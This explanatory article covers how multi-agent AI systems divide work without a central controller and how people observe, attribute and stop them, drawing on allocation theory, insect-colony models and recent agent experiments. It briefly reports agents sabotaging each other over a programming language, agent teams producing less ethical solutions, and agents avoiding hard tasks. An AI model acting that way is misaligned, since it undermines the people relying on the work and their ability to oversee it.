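# Decentralised task allocation and oversight in multi-agent AI systems

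## What it means to divide and oversee work without a central controller

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs that run at the same time and can affect one another's work. Sixteen of them might write one piece of software together, or a few dozen might search a body of code for security flaws. The group needs a way to settle who does what, and the people responsible for it need a way to see what it does and correct it. A central controller, human or software, can meet both needs by assigning the parts and collecting the results. Ant colonies, some teams of robots and some groups of language-model programs work without one.

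### The basic terms

An agent is a program, today usually a language model with tools, that chooses its own actions over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Ordinary software can also run unattended for long periods, but *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes it from an agent: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". For example, a Kubernetes operator, which keeps a cluster of servers in a required state, applies corrections that a developer specified in advance. An agent works out its course of action after it receives a goal, so an overseer cannot learn what it will do by reading its code.

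An orchestrator is a single agent or program that splits a job, assigns the parts and collects the results. In the Research system built by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, the orchestrator is a lead agent that analyses the user's question, develops a strategy and starts subagents to search different aspects of the question in parallel.

A system is decentralised when no single component assigns all the work or sees the whole state. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes groups of this kind, in which each agent decides from its own local information and communicates directly with its peers. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) places central and decentralised designs on one scale, according to how much of the decision the upper level leaves to the agents below. An orchestrator that dictates every step is near the centralised end, while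 one that sets a goal and leaves the method open is some way towards the decentralised end.

Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages, through a shared medium that several of them can read and change, such as a code repository, a database or a cache. For example, one agent may rewrite a file that another later reads. Reid and colleagues call this medium the "substrate" and argue that governance must cover it as well as the agents that use it.

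### The allocation problem

Task allocation means deciding which agent does which task, and when. *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) gave the problem a mathematical form that applies to software agents as well as robots. For each agent i and task j, the value u(i,j) is the quality the agent is expected to deliver minus the expected cost. The value is zero if the agent cannot do the task or if the cost would exceed the quality. An agent expected to deliver quality 20 at cost 10 therefore has the same value as one expected to deliver quality 15 at cost 5.

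Let x(i,j) equal 1 if agent i gets task j, and 0 otherwise. The simplest allocation problem is then to choose the x(i,j) so as to

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ u(i,j) · x(i,j)

subject to Σⱼ x(i,j) ≤ 1 for every agent i, and Σᵢ x(i,j) ≤ 1 for every task j.

Each agent takes at most one task, and each task goes to at most one agent. The "greedy" rule, which takes the best available pairing first, can do badly. Suppose agent A is worth 10 on the first task and 9 on the second, while agent B is worth 9 and 1. The greedy rule gives A the first task and B the second, for a total of 11. Swapping them yields 18. The greedy total is always at least half the best possible total. Gerkey and Matarić found that several robot systems used this rule or a close variant, though their designers had described them in quite different terms.

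Finding an exact answer takes little computation at this scale. On a single 700-megahertz processor, the Hungarian method, an algorithm from 1955, solved problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second. A suitable auction among the robots reaches the same optimum, so the problem itself doesn't require a central controller. The case for one depends on practical matters, above all whether one machine can receive all the values u(i,j) before they go out of date.

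An assignment is "optimal" here only in the sense that no other assignment scores higher on the system's estimates. Those estimates contain errors, and anything left out of u(i,j) has no effect on the result, however important it is. Reid and colleagues note that language models frequently misstate their confidence, so a language-model agent's assessment of its own fitness for a task is probably weaker evidence than a robot's measured distance from a target.

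Real jobs often depart from the simplest form. Gerkey and Matarić sort them by three distinctions:

- **Single-task or multi-task robots.** A robot may be able to carry out only one task at a time, or several at once.
- **Single-robot or multi-robot tasks.** A task may need exactly one robot, or the combined effort of a group.
- **Instantaneous or time-extended assignment.** The system may know only enough to assign the present tasks, or enough about future ones to plan a schedule.

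The formula above covers single-task robots, single-robot tasks and instantaneous assignment. Changing any one of these conditions makes the problem strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a practical amount of time. Group tasks, for example, are hard to assign because a group's value is not the sum of its members' values, since a team that lacks one necessary skill may be worth nothing, and because there are so many possible groups. Sixteen agents can form 65,535. Designers therefore use approximations. When tasks arrive one by one and busy robots can't be reassigned, giving each task to the free robot best suited to it achieves at least a third of the total value possible with perfect foresight, which is the most any rule can guarantee without a forecast of later tasks.

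Gerkey and Matarić also make what they call a strong assumption, that tasks are independent. This fails when a robot explores a building, because the effort of visiting one room depends on which room the robot visited before. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* extends the scheme to tasks with such dependencies. These matter a good deal for software agents. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), coordination becomes much harder in large programming projects, where the dependencies between parts change as the work goes on.

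### What can be central and what can be spread out

Calling a system "decentralised" does not specify who decides, who holds the information, or who has the authority to stop the work. Common classifications combine some of these questions. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists four layouts for language-model groups: centralised, hierarchical, decentralised, and a shared message pool that all agents can read and write to. The message pool determines where information is held, but a group that uses one could assign decisions in almost any way.

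*A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies* (2026) argues that robots can share a message board without making their system central. The board gives every robot information about completed rounds, but each robot keeps its own policy and learning state. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, separate information from coordination to make experiments fair. If one design beats another but its agents also see more documents or use more tools, the extra information may explain the whole gain.

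In a programming experiment from early 2026, the two questions have different answers. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes sixteen copies of Claude that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. No orchestrator assigned the work, so decisions about who did what were spread across the group. Each agent usually picked the "next most obvious" problem and reserved it with a claim, a visible mark that a task is taken. The claim was a small text file in a shared folder, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another.

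Information was largely centralised. The agents worked on separate copies of the code, but they returned their changes to one repository, and each new session started without memory and had to rely on the notes there to understand the state of the project. Authority was even more centralised. Carlini wrote the tests that showed the agents whether they were making progress, and ran the script that started a new session whenever an old one ended. The agents had no say in when the project finished, although one accidentally killed its own loop. One researcher could therefore shut the system down, even though the way tasks were chosen was decentralised.

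A system can also split the power to make decisions. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, 45 agents chose for themselves where to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and reviewed each other's findings on a shared forum. A separate arbiter agent then ruled on whether each finding was new and valid.

### The methods and their origins

Methods for dividing work without a controller fall into three families. In the first, agents respond to local signals, such as the length of a queue, and take up a task when its signal reaches their response threshold, the level at which they become likely to act. In the second, agents bid by stating a task's value to them or the resources they would need to do it, and the best offer wins. An example is the Contract Net, a protocol in which one agent announces a task and others compete for it. In the third, agents read and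 change a shared record, so that traces of earlier work prompt later work, an effect called stigmergy.

These ideas come from several fields. Distributed AI took shape around 1980, when researchers asked how problem-solving programs on separate computers could share one job. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov trace today's designs to two tools from computer science: the actor model of 1973, in which programs interact only by messages, and Linda, a 1985 system in which programs coordinate through a common store of data without naming each other. Studies of social insects described colonies that divide their labour without any insect directing the rest, and by the early 1990s roboticists were building teams that worked in a similar way. Roboticists disagreed about whether robots should negotiate explicitly or just follow simple local rules, though either method could get them to push a box together.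 *Analysis of dynamic task allocation in multi-robot systems* describes methods that rely on local sensing alone as robust and scalable, but difficult to design because they lack formal analysis. Gerkey and Matarić preferred explicit cooperation, partly because the behaviour of the alternative was so hard to predict.

Language-model agents use these methods but break some of the assumptions behind them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov note that the same input can produce different outputs, that messages are free text with no guaranteed format, and that meaning can drift over several exchanges even when no single message contains an obvious error. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found in mid-2026 that few of them deliberately built systems of connected agents. Coding tools were an exception, and those mostly used an orchestrator. Otherwise, agents working for different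 employees might interact through documents, calendars and codebases that nobody had set up for coordination.

### Observing, attributing and intervening

Oversight is the ability to see what agents do, trace an outcome to its causes, and correct or stop the agents. This definition includes tracing causes, which Reid and colleagues treat as a separate practice, because someone who cannot tell which agent caused a failure does not know which one to correct. Checking each agent on its own is not enough. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that errors which are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network, and that agents can faithfully serve their principals (the people or organisations they act for) and still come into conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

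**Observing** agents is easiest when there is an orchestrator, because every assignment and result passes through it. Sixteen agents that report to an orchestrator use 16 channels, whereas sixteen that can all talk to each other form 120 pairs and may also influence one another through files without sending a message. Each agent holds only its own part of the reasoning, so no single record contains all of it unless somebody builds a common log. When the agents belong to several organisations, each organisation's logs normally record only what happens inside it.

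**Attributing** an outcome means finding the agent, and preferably the action, that caused it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines this exactly for failures. In a run with steps numbered 1 to T, the failure step t* is the earliest step after which every feasible continuation ends in failure, and the responsible agent is the one whose action at t* caused the failure. This definition relies on a single sequence of steps with one agent acting at each, but in a decentralised system many agents act at once. Foster therefore argues that attribution needs a partial order of events, where each event is placed before those it could have influenced and unrelated events are left unordered.

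Attributing a failure is difficult even with a complete log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared automatic methods on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, and found that all of them were markedly worse at identifying the faulty step than at identifying the faulty agent. Longer logs tend to make attribution more ambiguous because the decisive error is further from its visible symptoms. In some failures, no agent is at fault. For example, two agents may each make a change that works alone but fails in combination with the other. If nothing later can repair the mismatch, the definition assigns the failure to whichever agent acted second.

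**Intervening** means correcting or stopping the agents while it still makes a difference. An orchestrator can withhold the next assignment. Without one, a stop order has to reach every agent separately, and other agents may keep building on the traces a stopped agent has left in the shared medium. A failure can also spread through a group of agents faster than a person can react. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that two traditional remedies, emergency switches and rollbacks, will always work on agents, whose actions are sometimes irreversible. They also observe that close supervision is costly and removes some of the autonomy that made the agents worth deploying. When agents have different owners, no one may have the authority to shut down the whole system. Each organisation can halt its own agents, but it cannot alone reverse an action that has already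 taken effect inside another organisation.

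## Deciding how much to decentralise

Most of these difficulties disappear when one agent does the whole job, because a single log holds its reasoning and a single command stops it. A designer therefore needs a reason to use more than one. The usual reasons are speed, a wider search, or the fact that the work belongs to several people who each have an agent of their own. There are four basic arrangements:

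- One agent works through the job in order and keeps what it learns in one memory. No information gets lost in messages, but the job can go no faster than that agent.
- Independent agents work in parallel and hand in their results without communicating. If one fails, the group loses only that agent's share. No agent corrects another's mistakes.
- An orchestrator directs workers and can check their results before combining them. The whole group then depends on the orchestrator.
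- Peers communicate and settle the division among themselves. The group can survive the loss of any member if another takes over its work, but the messages cost time and money, and no member answers for the whole.

### How separable the tasks are

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared these arrangements under controlled conditions. The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and maximum total number of reasoning steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. In the peer arrangement, agents debated in rounds until they reached a consensus, which is narrower than a group that shares out work. The table gives results for five of the six sets. The last three columns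 show the percentage change relative to one agent, so a rise from 35% to 63% appears as +81%.

| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Independent agents | Orchestrator and workers | Debating peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
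| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third estimates the effect on operations. Making an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it is a short sequence in which each step depends on the one before. When an orchestrator split it up, it assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Kim and colleagues rated the two sets of tasks almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a task's complexity is a poor guide to whether a team will help. Across all tasks and team designs, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

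Independent agents did worst on four of the five sets in the table. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any check before the results are combined. They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times with an orchestrator, but these figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the amplification figure did not significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams.

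### What communication costs

A single agent in these experiments took 7.2 turns of reasoning on average. Debating peers took 26.1, an orchestrator with workers 27.7, and a hybrid in which the workers could also message each other 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns T to the number of agents n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling the group roughly triples the number of turns, and ten agents would need about 157 turns. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once the group exceeds three or four. That limit probably applies only to groups that talk in rounds. The sixteen agents that wrote Carlini's compiler coordinated through files in a repository, and the compute needed to read a file does not depend on how many pairs of agents might talk.

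Kim and colleagues also argue that adding agents does harm once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This cut-off held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. But the 45% figure comes from dividing one regression coefficient by another, and the first is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It is therefore better to treat the rule as a tendency for teams to add little when a single agent already does well.

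A later test with newer models supports the tendency but contradicts the cut-off. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), Katrina Drozdov had GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications, both alone and as a lead with up to five subagents. At medium effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons, Sol alone passed 77.6% of the tests, far above the cut-off, yet a team raised the score to 84.9% at 2.5 times the cost. The other three comparisons showed no statistically significant gain. At maximum effort, an Opus team cost $122 per application, compared with $24 for one agent, and took more than twice as long, mostly because every subagent repeatedly reads its own copy of the specification and its working notes.

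Another, simpler way to improve Sol was to run one agent at maximum effort, which scored 89%. This cost $4.82 per application, against $3.07 for the medium-effort team, and took about three times as long, so someone in a hurry might reasonably prefer the team. Vals AI ran each setup only once and tested only one kind of software.

Other controlled comparisons favour the single agent. *Do More Agents Help?* (Tao Lin, 2026) compared one agent with six multi-agent designs on ten benchmarks, all using GPT-4.1 and the same tools. At most one of the six beat the single agent, and the other five trailed it by 2.6 to 11.3 points. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding agents working together did worse than one.

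### When a group searches more widely

Searching for security flaws suits a group because the flaws one agent finds still count if another agent misses something. In Anthropic's bug search, 45 agents received the same prompt, and each had its own virtual machine. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens, or fragments of text. Independent agents, each directed to a specific part of the code, found 21 flaws while producing 6.5 million tokens.

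The group found nearly thirteen times as many flaws as the independent agents, but coordination accounts for much less than that. The group also used four times as many tokens, so its advantage per token was about threefold. About half of the flaws it found were outside the core code that Anthropic had assigned to the independent agents. Within the core code, the group found roughly five flaws per million tokens, counting its whole budget, and the independent agents found three. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis.

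The comparison also changed two things at once, since the agents in the group could talk to each other and could choose where to look. Anthropic did not test independent agents with the same freedom to choose, so the experiment can't show how much talking contributed. The agents in the group did build tools for themselves and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which is some evidence that the group did more than search a larger area.

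Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. But the group found 266 flaws, including 254 that the independent agents missed, and the independent agents added only nine more. An attacker needs only one flaw, so there is still a case for assigning some agents to cover the most important code systematically.

Communication can also narrow a search. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Independent agents solved 35% of them (about 8 problems), a team of four solved 57% (about 13), and a group that worked in phases solved 78% (about 18). Agents that collaborate tend to settle too early on one line of reasoning, which the researchers call an "idea basin". The phased group explored alternatives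 and had a team check each promising answer. With only 23 problems, the exact percentages could easily shift, but the gap between the independent agents and the phased group is large.

Lattimer and colleagues propose "Agent Management Science", a field that would take its hypotheses from research on human organisations. In another of their experiments, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure depended on the task and gained up to 13 points.

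### When the parts must fit together

In the bug search, no agent built on another's work. To study agents that must build on each other's work, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy web game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. The agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into the shared code.

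Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests. The decline was steep for the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Newer models merged most of theirs, but a high merge rate can mean that agents are avoiding each other. Anthropic therefore also measured code sharing, which is how much of an agent's files other agents had written, weighted towards the files where the agent had written most. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored low because a typical agent kept largely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a good deal of shared work.

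Anthropic also tried three prompts. The first told the agents to form teams, the second prescribed roles such as core programming and play testing, and the third made one agent the "CEO" and told the rest to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad, with inscrutable interfaces and a pace that no human player could follow. Merging and sharing code are therefore measures of coordination and poor indicators of product quality.

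Cursor, which makes programming tools, got more out of a hierarchy of agents than out of agents working as equals. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes projects on which hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code. At first the agents were equals that coordinated through a shared file, which each agent locked while claiming a task. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, because some held the lock too long or failed before releasing it. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write only if the file had changed since the agent read it. That removed the waiting, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a whole problem.

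Cursor responded by separating planning from execution. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete, according to Willison's (2026) commentary. Wilson Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a later version in which thousands of agents worked on a web browser for a week and made the vast majority of the changes to it. Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use and expected flaws in the code.

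This is a company's account of its own development work, without a controlled comparison, so other improvements may explain part of the gain. The gain can still be reconciled with Anthropic's result. Cursor's workers received specific tasks and did nothing else, while Anthropic's "CEO" seems to have had only the authority that a prompt could give it. Carlini's sixteen peer agents managed without a planner, perhaps because a compiler's tests already show what remains to be done.

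Hierarchy doesn't guarantee ethical conduct. In another Anthropic study, groups of agents with different roles acted as a consultancy and as a software team. Their solutions were more effective than a single agent's but less ethical. Measuring performance alone would not have revealed the ethical difference.

### One principal or several

All of these groups worked for one principal. When several people send their own agents to use the same resource, nobody may be able to appoint a planner. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent serving every user, which it calls a coordinator, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. The researchers wrote 77 scenarios in four environments and have announced the release of 74 of them as a benchmark, MAMUBench. The figures in the table are for Claude Opus 5, in teams whose agents could message one another.

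| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | Fix that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for research jobs | Share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | A stated order of priority |
| Full clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% | Firm rules for booking |
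| Group meal order or travel booking | One user's explicit request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate | No checkout until the agent has read its messages |

The failures had different causes. With the computing budget, a smaller share of agents took part as teams grew. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own helped at every size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, the team beat the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order of priority, so they had probably lacked an agreed ranking of the work.

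A lead made almost no difference to the group orders. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes and let only a lead check out, 47% succeeded, against 46% for a plain rerun. The problem was that the agent placing the order had often not received the user's request by the time it paid, even though someone had almost always sent it. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%.

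In the clinic, messaging could lower the success rate. Opus 5 teams that could use only the shared calendar and patient notes succeeded 81% of the time, against 70% for teams whose agents could also message each other. The most effective fix was a set of instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before the call ended. These instructions raised the messaging teams' success from 71% to 95%. The coordinator succeeded 84% of the time, but it had not received the same instructions.

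The clinic also shows that a group can better tolerate losing an agent when others take over its work. The test software retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. In GPT-5.6-terra teams without a message channel, 75 later calls to retired agents went unanswered. At least 63 of the callers were urgent patients, and none of those patients got an appointment in time. The other agents were still running, but each patient depended on one agent and no other took over. In the bug search, losing an agent would have reduced the group's capacity only slightly.

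These comparisons favour the coordinator by letting it see every user's request, but real users may not want to reveal that much to a shared agent. Where users do accept a coordinator, it also avoids the open conflict that can arise when agents have incompatible orders, as when Anthropic's agents sabotaged each other over which language to use for the same program.

### Whether newer models change the lessons

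The business professor Ethan Mollick had expected that people would need to design organisations of agents carefully, much as they build companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) he changed his mind and argued that models can learn to organise work, as they learn other skills. The Vals AI test offers some support for this, because both leads received the same short instruction and developed different methods. Sol's lead divided the application among parallel subagents within minutes, while Opus's lead usually wrote a common specification first and then used successive waves of builders and testers.

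But the other recent experiments limit this argument. Lattimer and colleagues more than doubled a late-2026 model's success rate by changing how its agents worked together, so organisation still matters even if a model could in principle devise it. The teams in *Worse Together* also used recent models and still did worse than the coordinator. A capable agent can plan well for its own user without knowing how that user's needs rank against everyone else's. Newer models mainly weaken the case for scripting roles in detail when there is one principal. If anything, they strengthen the case for trying a single agent first, because a team has less room to improve on a better model.

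### A decision procedure

Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back, but it was much worse at predicting success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task. A trial on the actual job is therefore worth more than a general formula. The evidence supports taking the decisions in this order:

1. Give one agent a sample of the job, first at normal and then at high effort. Record its success rate, cost and time, and stop there if the results are good enough.
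2. List the parts of the job and ask whether someone could check each one without seeing the others. If so, use independent agents.
3. If a discovery in one part should change where other agents look, let them communicate, but only after they have explored separately.
4. If the parts must fit together, have one agent define how they connect, assign the pieces and test the whole.
5. If the agents serve different principals, agree on an order of priority before they start and build the essential rules into the tools they share.
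6. Decide who takes over when an agent fails, including the orchestrator.
7. Compare the chosen design with one agent on the same sample, counting the full cost of both.

Suppose a company wants to find passwords that programmers have left in the code of 200 internal programs. One agent handles a sample of ten accurately but would need weeks for the rest. Each program can be checked separately, and there is one principal, so independent agents working from a fixed list are enough. If one fails, another can check that program from the beginning. A second round might give a few agents a shared forum and let them choose where to look, since a password found in one program may reveal a habit that its author repeated elsewhere. The company should compare the two rounds on the same programs, so that it does not mistake a larger search area for better coordination.

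Now suppose the company wants its online shop to accept several currencies. The database, price calculation, checkout and invoices must all represent amounts of money the same way. A single agent at high effort is the natural starting point. If it is accurate but too slow, a lead can write down the common format, give the parts to three or four workers, and run a complete purchase in each currency before merging anything. A new lead can also use the written format to continue if the first one fails. If the finance department and the shop team send their own agents, the departments first need to agree whose changes take priority. The merging tool can then block a change until the agent submitting it has read the other side's messages.

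## Letting agents pick tasks from local signals

The password search can run from a fixed list because the company knows all the work in advance. Most continuing work is less predictable. Bug reports arrive in bursts, tests start to fail, and an agent handling one kind of job may stop. One remedy is to let each agent watch a local signal, such as the length of a queue, and decide for itself whether to join in. Biologists have two main accounts of how insect colonies do something similar. In the threshold account, an insect responds to signs of undone work. In the encounter account, it responds to how often it meets nestmates busy with a task.

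### The response-threshold model

Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg published the response-threshold model in 1996. Each task gives off a signal, for example the hunger of the larvae, and each worker has its own threshold for that signal. Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg, in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, a 1998 extension of the model, write the probability that a worker takes up the task as

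P = s² / (s² + θ²)

where s is the strength of the signal and θ is the worker's threshold. When the two are equal, the probability is one half. The signal itself depends on how much work gets done:

change in s per unit of time = δ − α × (share of the group working on the task)

Here δ is the rate at which demand grows, and α measures how efficiently the work reduces it.

Suppose the signal is the number of code changes waiting for review. Agent A has a threshold of 2 and agent B a threshold of 10. With four changes waiting, A responds with probability 16/(16 + 4) = 0.80 and B with probability 16/(16 + 100) = 0.14. A does most of the reviewing, which keeps the queue so short that B seldom joins in. Anyone reading the logs would think A was the specialist. If A then fails, the queue grows. When it reaches ten, B responds with probability 100/(100 + 100) = 0.50 and takes over without being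 instructed to. However, this happens late, because the backlog has to grow before B is likely to act.

The equations also give the size at which the backlog settles. Theraulaz and colleagues assume that a working insect stops with a fixed probability p per unit of time, and in one simulation they set δ = 1, α = 3 and p = 0.2. With these values, the signal holds steady when a third of the group is working. If there is only one task and all thresholds are equal, this happens when P = 0.1, so s settles at a third of θ. Halving every threshold would halve this backlog. But lower thresholds cannot help a group that is too small or too slow. Because the insects pause between bouts of work, at most 83% of the group is active at any moment, so the backlog grows without limit if δ is more than 83% of α.

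### Identical agents and learned specialities

When all thresholds are equal and fixed, no lasting specialists emerge, but the group can still divide the work by chance. If the signal equals the threshold, each of twenty agents responds with probability 0.5, so usually between eight and twelve respond. *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* (Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2021) uses a general form of the rule, with an adjustable exponent in place of the 2. A larger exponent makes the curve more like a switch. With a very large one, none of the twenty agents responds when the signal is just below the threshold, and all of them respond when it is just above.

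Language-model agents are often copies of one model with one prompt. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Waggle* that identical agents following the same deterministic rule from a symmetric starting point remain symmetric until something distinguishes them, such as different tasks, positions, histories or random numbers. Without such a difference, the group cannot pick out one member to do a job.

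Workers that start out identical can come to specialise through experience. In the 1998 model, a worker's threshold for a task falls while it performs the task (learning) and rises while it does not (forgetting). Theraulaz and colleagues started five simulated workers with identical thresholds of 500 for each of two tasks. Small random differences in what each worker encountered grew until three specialised in one task and two in the other. Because both tasks required the same total effort, the pair each spent about 80% of their time on their task, compared with 55% for the trio. In a group of 100, slow forgetting turned every worker into a specialist, moderate forgetting produced distinct groups, and fast forgetting prevented specialisation.

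Learning also changes what happens after a failure. Theraulaz and colleagues removed all 50 specialists in one task from a simulated colony of 100. The remaining workers began to take over the task if the specialists were gone for more than about 1,700 time units, and tended to keep it after the specialists returned if the absence lasted more than 3,700. Restarting a failed agent in a group that learns this way may therefore not restore the old division of tasks.

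### Regulating work by encounters

The biologist Deborah Gordon explains ant colony behaviour mainly by interactions between ants. When two ants briefly touch antennae, each can detect the chemicals on the other's body. *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects* (Gordon, 2015) describes how the rate and kind of these contacts influence what an ant does next. Together the contacts form an interaction network. In a group of software agents, such a network can also be used for monitoring.

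Gordon's main example is a harvester ant of the American south-west. It forages for scattered seeds and doesn't lay pheromone trails, the chemical paths that lead some other ants to food. A forager almost always searches until it finds a seed, then carries it straight home. When seeds are plentiful, foragers come back sooner, so the ants waiting in the entrance tunnel meet them more often and leave more quickly. In this way the colony adjusts its foraging to the food supply without any ant measuring that supply.

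Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, express this as a rule for r, the rate at which ants leave the nest. In each short time slot n,

rₙ = max(r₀, rₙ₋₁ + c·Aₙ − q·Dₙ₋₁ − d)

Every forager that returns with food (A) raises the departure rate r by c. Every departure in the previous slot (D) lowers it by q, because the next ant needs time to reach the top of the tunnel. The rate decays by d in each slot but never drops below r₀, since a few ants leave even when none return. The number of departures varies randomly around r.

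The researchers set q to 0.05 and d to zero. When the rate is above its minimum, each return leads to c/q departures on average. If c is 0.05, one ant leaves for each that returns. If c is 0.10, two leave, and foraging grows while the food lasts. When returns stop, the expected rate falls by 5% per slot and halves in about 14 slots.

To test the rule, Prabhakar and colleagues ran 62 field trials with 13 colonies, in which they kept foragers from returning for about three minutes. Departures fell and then recovered with a lag. They chose the best value of c for each trial separately, which makes a good fit easier to obtain. As a stricter check, they took c from two of a colony's trials and applied it to its others, which changed the error by 15.5% on average. The simulated departures followed returns more closely than the real ones did, probably because the model leaves out the weather and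 the shape of each nest.

Prabhakar, a computer scientist, recognised that the rule resembles the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which prevents congestion on the internet. A computer sending a file receives an acknowledgement for each packet of data that arrives. It sends faster when acknowledgements come back quickly and slows down when they take longer. Carey (2012), in the Stanford Report, writes that both systems also begin with a burst that tests conditions and stop after a long silence, which for the ants means 20 minutes without a returning forager. The published equation has no such time-out, because r₀ keeps a few ants leaving indefinitely. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* adds the time-out and describes the response as multiplicative, whereas the 2012 rule adds a fixed amount for each return. The likeness therefore lies in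 the use of feedback, because the formulas differ.

The best value of c depends on the resources each trip uses. Foragers lose water in the heat, and colonies get water from the seeds they eat. Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman (2013), in *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity*, found that returning foragers had a stronger effect on departures when the air was more humid. According to Gordon, colonies that foraged less on hot, dry days were more likely to have offspring colonies, and foraging less did not reduce their survival. A group of software agents might likewise respond less readily when each attempt uses a lot of computing.

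### How group size changes the division

The same individual rule can produce different allocations in small and large groups. Pacala, Gordon and Godfray (1996), in *Effects of social group size on information transfer and task allocation*, modelled workers that switch tasks in response to their surroundings and each other. In the two-task version, an unsuccessful worker may find the other task by chance or be recruited to it by a worker succeeding there. *How many more is different?* (2025) reanalyses this model and finds that smaller groups can abandon the task whose signal they encounter less often, while large enough groups staff both, though unevenly.

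Chance explains the difference. When the tasks are equally difficult, recruitment between them balances out on average. But in a small group, a few recruitments in a row in the same direction can leave a task with no agents, and then nobody is left there to recruit others back. A rule that works with forty agents may therefore leave a task undone with four. Gordon reports that real harvester-ant colonies also change with size. Workers in small, young colonies often switch between maintaining the nest and foraging, whereas in large, old colonies separate groups do the two jobs as long as conditions stay the same.

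### Which account the evidence supports

Neglected work strengthens the signal in the threshold model until someone responds, but it produces hardly any signal in the harvester-ant model, where the signal comes from workers that succeed. Thresholds therefore suit work that must get done, such as reviewing code, and encounter rules suit searches that should slow down when they stop producing results. The harvester-ant rule also sets only how many ants go out. As *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system* points out, it does not distribute them among food sources of different quality.

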